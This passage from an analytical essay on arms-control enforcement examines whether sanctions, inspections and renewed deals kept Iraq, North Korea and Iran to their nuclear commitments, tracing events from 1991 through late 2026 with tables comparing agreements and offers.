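Suppose a government values the end of sanctions at 10 and the harm from a full confession at 2, because confessing reveals weakness and makes rebuilding harder. If confessing raises the chance of relief from 10% to 60%, the expected gain is 5, which exceeds the harm, so the government should confess. If a likely veto means confessing raises the chance only from 10% to 20%, the expected gain is 1, and the government should keep quiet. At those odds, the sanctions would have to hurt more than twice as much to make confession worthwhile. The deterrence condition has the same weakness if a state expects to suffer the penalty whether or not it violates.

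The timing limits how much doubt about sanctions relief can explain. Iraq filed its first false declarations in April 1991, before Bush made his statement, when Resolution 687 had just offered an end to the oil export ban. It was hiding weapons then because it wanted to keep them. Doubt about relief fits the breakdown of 1997 and 1998 much better, after Iraq had disclosed a great deal and received little in return. Even then Saddam must have thought relief possible, because his wish for it kept him from making new weapons. He may have expected sanctions to collapse as Russia and France lost patience. For that he needed inspectors to find nothing but did not need to convince Washington.

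Saddam also had enemies to deter. Many Iraqi leaders believed that chemical weapons had saved the country in the war with Iran and had helped keep the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. As a prisoner he had reasons to shape his story, but the fear was plausible. By 2002 Iraq also faced a practical obstacle, because it had destroyed much of the evidence it needed to prove its compliance. A firm promise of sanctions relief would probably have secured more cooperation after 1995, but it could not have replaced the missing records.

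### How long the penalties lasted

Inspections lasted about seven years in each country, from 1920 to 1927 in Germany and from 1991 to 1998 in Iraq. In both cases, the enforcing states began to quarrel well before the inspectors left, and the violator exploited their disagreements. These cases show that even victors with overwhelming force may struggle to hold a coalition together for a decade, particularly when some members see more to gain from trade or reconciliation than from strict enforcement. Two cases are too few, however, to suggest that seven years is a natural limit.

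Sanctions on Iraq lasted much longer, from August 1990 to May 2003, partly because ending them required a vote that the United States could block. The Allied garrisons in the Rhineland also remained by default, and the last left in 1930. By contrast, each new occupation or round of bombing required a fresh decision, and the coalitions split over those decisions. Penalties that continue unless someone ends them therefore seem easier to keep up. But the American veto that preserved the sanctions also gave Iraq less reason to cooperate.

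Some evidence would change this reading. If Iraqi records showed that Saddam was about to restart weapons production in 2002, the sanctions would look closer to failure than the Iraq Survey Group's findings suggest. If they showed that he had been ready to disclose everything in return for a guaranteed end to sanctions, American policy would be more to blame. For Germany, it would help to know whether the army would have stopped its evasions if the Allies had stayed in the northern Rhineland after 1926. The best test would be a wider search for coalitions that kept up costly penalties for 15 or 20 years. Koch and colleagues chose only cases in which a state had violated its agreement, so their sample excludes cases in which the prospect of a lasting penalty prevented any violation.

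## Do new deals reward violation? North Korea, 1992 to 2026

North Korea had not recently been defeated in a war when it signed its nuclear agreements, and American officials feared that attacking it would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The governments trying to stop its weapons programme therefore had weaker penalties available than the victors had used against Germany and Iraq, and they relied more on new agreements and inducements. The cycle of agreement and violation repeated several times, so North Korea's history is a good test of whether new deals reward violation.

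### The 1992 agreements and the first crisis

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying two power reactors, which never arrived. It then had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It let two such periods pass without concluding one, and in 1989 demanded that the United States first remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced their removal in September 1991, and North Korea signed two agreements the following January.

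In a joint declaration, North and South Korea promised not to make or possess nuclear weapons, or to have plants for extracting plutonium or enriching uranium. The text, in the PA-X database of peace agreements (1992), allowed inspections only at sites both sides had agreed on. The two governments met 13 times without agreeing on any sites. South Korea wanted to inspect the North's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, while North Korea wanted to inspect American bases.

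The other agreement, on IAEA safeguards, took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared seven nuclear facilities and 90 grams of plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that North Korea had more. It refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have held the missing evidence. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA Board found North Korea in noncompliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

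In June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force. In return, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". This wording mattered ten years later, when North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of its notice and could leave the treaty almost at once.

For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their monitoring equipment. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its working reactor in a way that kept inspectors from finding out how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA's Board suspended most technical assistance, and three days later North Korea left the agency. Washington considered sanctions and military action, but few allies supported either. North Korea had threatened to respond to sanctions with military force, and Koch and colleagues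 think South Korea and Japan may have taken the threat seriously. A visit by former American president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis.

### The Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. It also offered an assurance against nuclear attack, easier trade and progress towards diplomatic relations. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT, freeze its own reactors and related plants, and dismantle them once the new reactors were complete. North Korea did not have to comply fully with IAEA safeguards until a significant part of the reactor project was finished, just before the key nuclear components arrived.

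North Korea kept the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years, and IAEA inspectors stayed to verify it. The freeze covered a working 5-megawatt reactor and two unfinished ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts, which together would have had fifty times the working reactor's electrical capacity. Plutonium output rises roughly with a reactor's power, so the freeze may have prevented far more production at the unfinished reactors than it stopped at the working one.

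The United States had more trouble keeping its side. In *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But Congress controlled much of the money, and the president needed its help to carry out the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile, and it was also accused of building a secret underground nuclear site. Congress responded to both the next month by cutting $35 million for oil. It restored the money in October with new conditions, some of them about missiles, which the Agreed Framework did not cover.

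The reactors fell further behind. The United States, Japan and South Korea created the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to build them and deliver the oil. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, the consortium did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999. Its officials blamed legal and financial difficulties and the tension after the missile test, so by their account North Korea had caused part of the delay. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the first reactor was due to be finished.

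The delay also postponed North Korea's duty to open its facilities. By 2002 KEDO planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005. The IAEA had estimated it would need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, so it had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to finish in time. North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. Both sides were therefore behind schedule when the agreement collapsed.

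By December 2005 the United States had contributed $405.1 million to KEDO, Japan $498.8 million and South Korea $1,454.7 million, or about $2.36 billion in total. The American money went mainly on oil and administration. Most of the Japanese and South Korean money went on two reactors that KEDO never completed. North Korea got the oil and kept about $44.5 million worth of equipment and facilities when KEDO's staff left in 2006. It therefore gained much less than the total spending suggests.

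### The enrichment dispute

In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework named only plutonium facilities, but it also required North Korea to take steps to implement the 1992 joint declaration, which banned enrichment plants. North Korea later denied having an enrichment programme.

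KEDO stopped oil shipments in December 2002. Within the month North Korea ended the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals and ordered the inspectors out, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. KEDO suspended work on the reactors late that year and ended the project in 2006. Washington had pushed to end the project while South Korea resisted, according to Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*. The North Korean state news agency, KCNA (2005), blamed the United States and demanded compensation.

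Stopping the oil punished North Korea for an enrichment programme that even American officials thought was not very advanced, and North Korea responded by restarting its plutonium plants. But enrichment was a serious violation. In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. If KEDO had kept delivering oil, North Korea could have received it for freezing one route to a bomb while developing the other. Washington might have done better to keep the freeze in place while it negotiated over enrichment, though nobody can know whether North Korea would have agreed.

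### Why UN sanctions came only in 2006

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea 13 years after the IAEA referred the case. In 1994 the United States lacked allies willing to support sanctions, and the Agreed Framework then offered North Korea inducements instead. After North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, China blocked the Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal. The United States imposed some sanctions of its own, but it also wanted China's help with negotiations. China joined talks with the United States and North Korea in April 2003, and in August South Korea, Japan and Russia joined them in the Six-Party Talks.

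North Korea openly fired seven ballistic missiles in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device that October, and the UN Security Council responded to each. Evidence of the earlier violations had come from laboratory analysis, intelligence and a disputed admission. The tests left little room for doubt, which probably made it harder for China to shield North Korea completely.

### The Six-Party deals

The Six-Party Talks produced a joint statement in September 2005. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes and return to the NPT "at an early date". The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea. All five other parties offered energy aid, but they agreed only to discuss a light-water reactor at an appropriate time.

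Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern, which led to a freeze on about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea refused to carry out the statement until it got the money back. *The Six-Party Talks* (Gross, 2005) reported that it was boycotting the talks by the end of the year. A financial penalty for conduct outside the nuclear talks had given North Korea a reason, or an excuse, to delay disarmament.

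Four months after the nuclear test, the parties agreed on how to begin carrying out the 2005 statement. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon, disable its nuclear facilities and declare all its programmes. In return, the other five parties would supply up to a million tons of heavy fuel oil or equivalent aid, in equal shares. A second agreement in October 2007 repeated most of these commitments. Washington also arranged the return of the frozen money.

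According to Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a study for the US Congress, the United States, China and Russia had each delivered their full 200,000 tons by March 2009, and South Korea had delivered about 145,000. Japan delivered nothing because it wanted North Korea to resolve its abductions of Japanese citizens first. North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised total.

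North Korea shut down and partly disabled Yongbyon, but disabled plants can be repaired. Its declaration of June 2008 left out enrichment, which Washington had agreed to defer. The paper North Korea used carried traces of enriched uranium, according to two former American officials cited by Koch and colleagues. The United States still eased trade restrictions and took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, though these steps brought few economic benefits. The talks failed in late 2008 when North Korea rejected the verification rules Washington wanted. In April 2009 it attempted a satellite launch, and the Council condemned the launch. North Korea then left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and the next month it tested another nuclear device.

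### The Leap Day deal and the summits

On 29 February 2012, Washington and Pyongyang separately announced the Leap Day deal. North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and let the IAEA monitor the enrichment halt. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. Less than three weeks later, North Korea said it would launch a satellite. American negotiators had reportedly warned that they would treat a satellite launch as a violation, and UN resolutions already forbade North Korea any launch using ballistic missile technology. North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April. Washington suspended the deal without delivering the food, and North Korea then abandoned its commitments.

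North Korea conducted four more nuclear tests between 2013 and September 2017. Sanctions grew much stronger, and by 2017 they had cut most of its economic ties except those with China.

In June 2018 President Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. Kim reaffirmed a commitment to work towards complete denuclearisation, but critics called the joint statement weaker than earlier agreements. North Korea, which had already paused long-range missile tests, also paused short-range ones, while Trump called off large military exercises with South Korea. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close some facilities at Yongbyon if the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on trade. The Americans wanted a wider freeze and a plan for full disarmament. The two sides reached no deal, and North Korea resumed short-range missile tests. Trump and Kim met briefly at the Korean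 border later that year, but the meeting changed little.

### Did violation earn better offers?

Koch and colleagues argue that North Korea repeatedly used provocations and the fear of its weapons to win concessions, which it kept without changing its aims. Defenders of negotiation, such as Sigal, give more weight to the eight-year freeze and to Washington's late deliveries. They can also point out that North Korea built up its arsenal after the deals ended.

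If each violation earned a better offer, the offers should have grown over time.

| Agreement | Main material benefit offered | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 1993 | None | Suspend its withdrawal from the NPT |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Two reactors, later priced at about $4.6 billion, and 500,000 tons of oil a year | Freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium facilities |
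| Six-Party agreements, 2007 | Up to 1 million tons of oil or equivalent aid in total | Disable Yongbyon and declare all nuclear programmes |
| Leap Day deal, 2012 | 240,000 tons of food | Halt tests and enrichment at Yongbyon under inspection |
| Singapore statement, 2018 | None | Work towards denuclearisation |

The criticism fits 1993 and 1994 well. After refusing inspections and threatening to leave the NPT, North Korea won a large package in return for steps that mostly repeated its existing obligations. Later material offers were smaller. The 2007 fuel package equalled only two years of oil under the Agreed Framework, and the 2018 joint statement contained no comparable economic offer.

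The political terms eventually moved in North Korea's favour. The 2007 agreements demanded more at the outset than the 1994 freeze had, but the Leap Day deal and the Singapore statement demanded less. In Singapore, Kim also became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president. These political gains may matter more than the oil, because a government that values its weapons above aid benefits when others stop insisting that it give them up, even if they give it less aid. The record therefore gives some support to worries about moral hazard, although the prospect of eventually being allowed to keep the weapon, more than money, is the incentive for other states.

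### What happened to the arsenal

North Korea had 20–30 warheads in 2019, according to estimates reported by Mint in November 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at 50 in January 2025 and 60 a year later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). SIPRI also estimated that North Korea had enough material for up to 90 warheads, including those already assembled.

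North Korea's arsenal grew fastest without a deal. Even if the country built all of its 2019 arsenal after the freeze ended in December 2002, it would have averaged fewer than two warheads a year until 2019. Since then it has added 30–40, or about five a year, and the latest annual increase was ten.

These estimates are rough because outsiders cannot count the warheads. Other experts put the assembled total at about 50, while *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's much higher estimate. Some of the apparent growth could come from changes in what analysts know or assume.

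Timing alone does not show that a deal would have slowed the growth. A programme with working plants and tested designs can expand faster than a new one. North Korea also pursued enrichment during the Agreed Framework, so part of its later capacity may date from the years when it was receiving oil. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon, but the agreements never gave inspectors a way to find or stop enrichment elsewhere.

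Records of when and why North Korea began enrichment would help settle the dispute. If it committed to the programme before the American delays, Sigal's account of the country as a state that retaliates in kind would look weaker. If it expanded the programme only after Congress held up the oil and the reactors fell behind schedule, Washington would bear more responsibility.

The years without a deal also weaken the case for penalties. The United States has given almost no aid since early 2009, and UN sanctions became much harsher, yet North Korea kept building nuclear weapons. The sanctions hurt enough that Kim offered to give up part of the Yongbyon nuclear complex for relief in 2019, but not enough to make him accept the American terms.

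### Why Chinese and Russian enforcement weakened

China accounted for more than 90% of North Korea's trade by 2017. Koch and colleagues think China skirted or even violated UN sanctions, probably to keep the North Korean government from collapsing. Chinese trade and the black market kept the North Korean elite supplied, which limited the effect of other countries' sanctions.

North Korea backed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and supplied rockets, artillery shells and later ballistic missiles, which left Russia with little reason to punish it. At a summit in 2023, President Vladimir Putin promised North Korea help with satellites. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's monitoring of sanctions evasion, and China abstained. Large thefts of cryptocurrency gave North Korea another source of money.

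As with Iraq, the sanctions remained in force because the United States could veto their removal. The monitoring needed regular renewal, so a single Russian veto ended it. Sanctions that continue by default are less useful if the monitoring that detects evasion can expire.

### Caps or disarmament in 2026

Trump tried to restart talks in his second term. In 2025 White House officials handed a letter for Kim to a North Korean diplomat outside the country's UN mission in New York. The diplomat later threw it, unopened, in front of an American representative, according to people who spoke to Mint. In February 2026 Kim said the United States could accept his nuclear programme and coexist peacefully, or face "eternal confrontation". Mint also reported that the two sides explored a meeting before Trump's trip to Asia that November, but Kim set conditions that Washington could not accept. A Trump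 administration official denied that anyone had tried to arrange one.

American officials have discussed a more limited bargain, in which the United States might formally end the Korean War and issue a statement that neither recognised North Korea as a nuclear power nor called for it to disarm. In return, it would seek caps on nuclear and missile tests. The White House says it remains committed to denuclearisation. South Korea has already moved away from putting immediate denuclearisation first, though experts doubted this would bring North Korea back to talks (Gong, 2026, *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?*).

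Moon Chung-in, a former adviser to the South Korean president, argues that North Korea will reject any talks about disarmament. In *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, an interview with Bahk (2026), he proposed first halting North Korea's nuclear and missile activities, then reducing its arsenal, and eliminating it only in the long run. North Korea would want sanctions relief, diplomatic relations and foreign investment in return. Moon expects that matching the two sides' demands will be very hard.

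The case for a cap is strongest if disarmament is out of reach, since each year without limits may add several warheads. Critics fear that a cap would alarm allies in South Korea, Japan and Europe by accepting an arsenal built in violation of earlier promises. Other governments might also conclude that a violator who holds out long enough can keep the weapon. North Korea has less need to compromise than in 2019 because Russian support has weakened the pressure on it. *Kim's Second Byungjin* (Seiler, 2026) argues that the country is expanding its arsenal while seeking normal relations with countries willing to tolerate it.

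The value of a cap would also depend on what it limited. Other countries can detect most nuclear and long-range missile tests without inspectors, so a cap on testing would be fairly easy to monitor. But if North Korea kept adding ten warheads a year, it would have about 110 after five years without breaking such a cap. To verify a limit on production, inspectors would have to find its enrichment plants and gain access to them, and disputes over access had already contributed to the failure of the agreements of 1992 and 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites IAEA reports of enrichment at Yongbyon and Kangson, and an American intelligence assessment that North Korea is probably building another plant at Yongbyon. In June 2026 North Korea's government also published a photograph of Kim at what it described as a new plant for bomb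 fuel, without disclosing the location.

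## Do penalties produce better agreements, and do they last? Iran, 2002 to 2026

Iran's government depends on oil exports, so sanctions could hurt it more than they hurt North Korea, whose economy is closed. Other countries tightened sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted a far more detailed agreement than any North Korea had signed. Iran complied with it for a little over three years, including the final year, after the United States had left.

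### Exposure and sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces the secret investment to a programme called the Amad Plan. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, mainly in response to international scrutiny and pressure. If so, exposure changed Iran's conduct before the UN imposed any sanctions.

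Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran first, and in late 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more sites and information than an ordinary safeguards agreement. In March 2005 Iran proposed a limited programme that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans wanted no enrichment at all, and in August Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

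The UN Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed its first sanctions that December, on nuclear and missile trade. By June 2010 it had added an arms embargo and restrictions on banks and shipping. Russia and China voted for every round. Iran's heaviest losses came from measures taken outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, but its nuclear programme kept growing, from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

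### The 2015 agreement

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from UN, European and many American sanctions. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb.

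The level of enrichment matters because the early stages take most of the work. A bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, so about 141 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of it. Enrichment removes the other material, leaving that kilogram in 27 kilograms of uranium at 3.67%, 1.7 kilograms at 60%, and 1.1 kilograms at 90%, the usual level for weapons. If we ignore losses, a state that has reached 3.67% has removed about 81% of the material it must remove to reach 90%, and a state that has reached 60% has removed more than 99%.

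The table compares the main limits with Iran's position in June 2025, as given in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| | JCPOA limit | Duration | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 15 years | 9,874.9 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years | More than 20,000 |
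| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60% |
| Additional Protocol | Applied | Iran to seek ratification by 2023 | Not applied since February 2021 |

Inspectors also monitored Iran's production of uranium ore and centrifuge parts, which made it harder to supply a hidden plant. The agreements with North Korea included no comparable monitoring. The IAEA verified Iran's implementation from 16 January 2016, when the limits took effect, to 8 May 2019. Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected the excess both times.

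Critics objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that, as Wasil and colleagues recount, it did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. The centrifuge limit would have expired in early 2026, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile in 2031.

### The party that owed the inducement leaves

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he did not need the Senate's consent to leave. The European governments stayed in but could not replace the economic benefits Iran lost, because their companies feared American sanctions. A payment channel they created for trade with Iran completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

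The deal gave Iran one remedy, which was to treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran waited a year and then used this clause in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the JCPOA's extra inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The IAEA says it will never be able to establish how many centrifuges Iran made afterwards.

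Iran's first steps were easy to reverse and gave the other parties time to restore its benefits. That fits a state retaliating for a broken promise better than one using the deal as cover. Enrichment to 60% is harder to explain as retaliation, since it went far beyond any civilian need Iran had shown and brought the country close to a bomb.

The withdrawal also reduced the value of later American promises. If sanctions relief is worth 1 a year to Iran for 15 years, the promise is worth 7.9 today at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. If Iran also expects a one-in-four chance each year after the first that Washington will leave the agreement for good, the promise is worth 3.1. Washington would then have to offer more than two and a half times as much relief a year to get the same restraint.

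### Sanctions or the concession on enrichment

Supporters of penalties credit the sanctions of 2012 for the 2015 deal. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to get the sanctions eased, and Iran then accepted limits it had refused for years. Others credit an American concession made in secret talks in Oman in March 2013, before Rouhani's election, when American officials indicated that they could accept some enrichment in Iran. The sanctions and the concession came too close together for timing alone to separate their effects, but evidence from other periods helps.

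| Period | Sanctions | Western position on enrichment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Light | None | Temporary suspension |
| 2006–2012 | Growing | Suspension before any deal | Programme expanded |
| 2013–2015 | Severe | Limited enrichment allowed | Interim deal, then the JCPOA |
| 2018–2020 | Severe | None | Iran exceeded the limits |
| 2021–2022 | Severe | Limited enrichment allowed | Talks to revive the JCPOA failed |

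Sanctions failed whenever the other side insisted that Iran give up enrichment, so accepting enrichment was probably necessary for an agreement. But it was not enough in the 2021–2022 talks, which failed even though President Joe Biden's administration accepted enrichment. Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not leave the agreement again, which Biden could not give.

No period combined light sanctions with the concession, so nobody can say whether Iran would have signed a similar deal without severe pressure. Its 2005 proposal suggests that it would have accepted some limits. After years of penalties, the JCPOA let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges, which was worse than the roughly 3,000 in the 2005 proposal, though that figure was only a first stage. The JCPOA also made Iran give up about 97% of its enriched uranium and accept much closer inspection, and Iran probably agreed to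 those stricter terms because of the sanctions.

### How snapback worked

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA in July 2015, contained the snapback rule. It worked in four steps:

1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
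3. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.
4. If the Council had not adopted it when the 30 days ended, the provisions of six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 applied again.

The United States tried to use the rule in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal. American lawyers replied that Resolution 2231 still listed the country by name, but the attempt failed.

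Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

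Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's own dispute procedure and had broken their promises first, for example by keeping sanctions in 2023 that they had agreed to lift. They also said every obligation under Resolution 2231 ended when it expired in October. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran was far over its limits. Resolution 2231 required only a participant's notification and a 30-day wait for this, so the Europeans had the better reading of its text. The complaint about the Europeans' conduct was stronger politically, because Iran had received little of the promised trade.

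No court is likely to settle the matter, and governments have acted on their own views. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board asked the agency to report again on the six old resolutions, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Russia and China did not recognise the sanctions. Snapback got around their vetoes but could not make them enforce the sanctions, which matters because China is Iran's main oil customer.

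The threat did produce one concession. On 9 September, twelve days after the notification, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but it declared the agreement void on 20 November, after the Board's request. Snapback was also a weak deterrent because the United States had already reimposed the most painful sanctions while Iran was complying, so the threatened UN measures added comparatively little.

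### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were to meet. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

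Before the attacks, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran has since kept inspectors away from all the bombed sites. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors still haven't seen the Isfahan plant and that the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

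Iran blames the attacks for the loss of inspection, and its foreign ministry spokesman said that any "non-compliance" stemmed from them (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The attacks explain why inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, but not the June 2025 finding, which concerned conduct since 2019, or Iran's decision to drop the Additional Protocol in 2021. The IAEA also lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit, yet between the agency's February and June 2026 reports, inspectors got into only the Bushehr power plant.

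Iran's fear that inspections help its enemies choose targets is harder to dismiss. Attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and if Iran expects more attacks, it has reason to hide what remains of its nuclear program. Iraq had made similar complaints about UNSCOM.

### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck Israel and American bases and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, according to Kurdistan24's *Possible Iran-US Deal Emerges Amid Fragile Ceasefire and Ongoing Tensions*.

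The blockade physically enforced sanctions. The National's *Why Iran's limited economic relief was easy come, easy go* (2026) cites shipping data showing that no Iranian tanker left the zone while the blockade lasted and that Iran's oil exports fell by 78% between April and May. The blockade gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, as did Iran's control of the strait for other countries.

US vice president JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament signed a memorandum of understanding electronically on 14 June. The two countries' presidents signed it on 17 June, according to The Media Line's *President Trump and Pezeshkian Digitally Sign MoU To End Iran War*. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, gives its 14 points as an American official read them out. The United States would lift the blockade within 30 days and immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil.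 Iran would let commercial ships through the strait without charge for 60 days and keep its nuclear programme as it was. They would use those 60 days to negotiate a final deal on sanctions and the nuclear programme.

Washington therefore gave economic relief before settling the nuclear dispute. The waivers were temporary, so it could withdraw them if Iran misbehaved. But the memorandum contained no general promise to readmit inspectors. Ynet's *Iran eyes billions in frozen assets* reports that American officials said Iran had made further nuclear commitments through private channels. Iran denied Vance's public claim that it had agreed to readmit inspectors, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Without a written text, nobody could prove whether Iran had made this promise or hold Iran to it.

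The memorandum collapsed over shipping before the nuclear talks achieved much. On 21 June Iran said it was closing the strait again because of Israeli attacks in Lebanon, where the memorandum also required an end to fighting. In early July Iran attacked three vessels. On 7 July, less than three weeks after the presidents signed the memorandum, the United States bombed Iran and revoked the oil waiver. It restored the blockade on 14 July, and Iran then withdrew from the memorandum, according to NDTV's *'Hormuz Control Is A Must'*. Iran said the United States had destroyed the agreement. Iran had attacked ships before the blockade was restored, though it could cite the fighting in Lebanon as an earlier breach.

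Because the oil waiver was easy to revoke, it gave Washington a quick penalty, but buyers and banks had little reason to make long-term plans around it. A sanctions lawyer told The National that this unpredictability would probably keep many customers away.

### Reported offers and the December deadlock

The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final deal. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), supporters argued that more than a year of patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. Russia and China, which can veto new sanctions, voted against the referral. Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*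 (2026).

On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported a new proposal from Qatar and Pakistan. The terms below come from an account of that report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). Neither the US nor Iran has agreed to them.

| | June memorandum (agreed) | November proposal (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | To be discussed | Up to 3.67% |
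| 60% uranium | At least dilution in Iran, by a method to be agreed | Dilution, possibly with a third country's help |
| Inspectors | IAEA to supervise the dilution | Return, with powers undecided |
| Economic relief | Oil waivers, access to frozen funds, and a plan for at least $300 billion in investment | $6–9 billion in frozen funds |
| Shipping | Strait reopens and blockade ends | Strait reopens and blockade ends |

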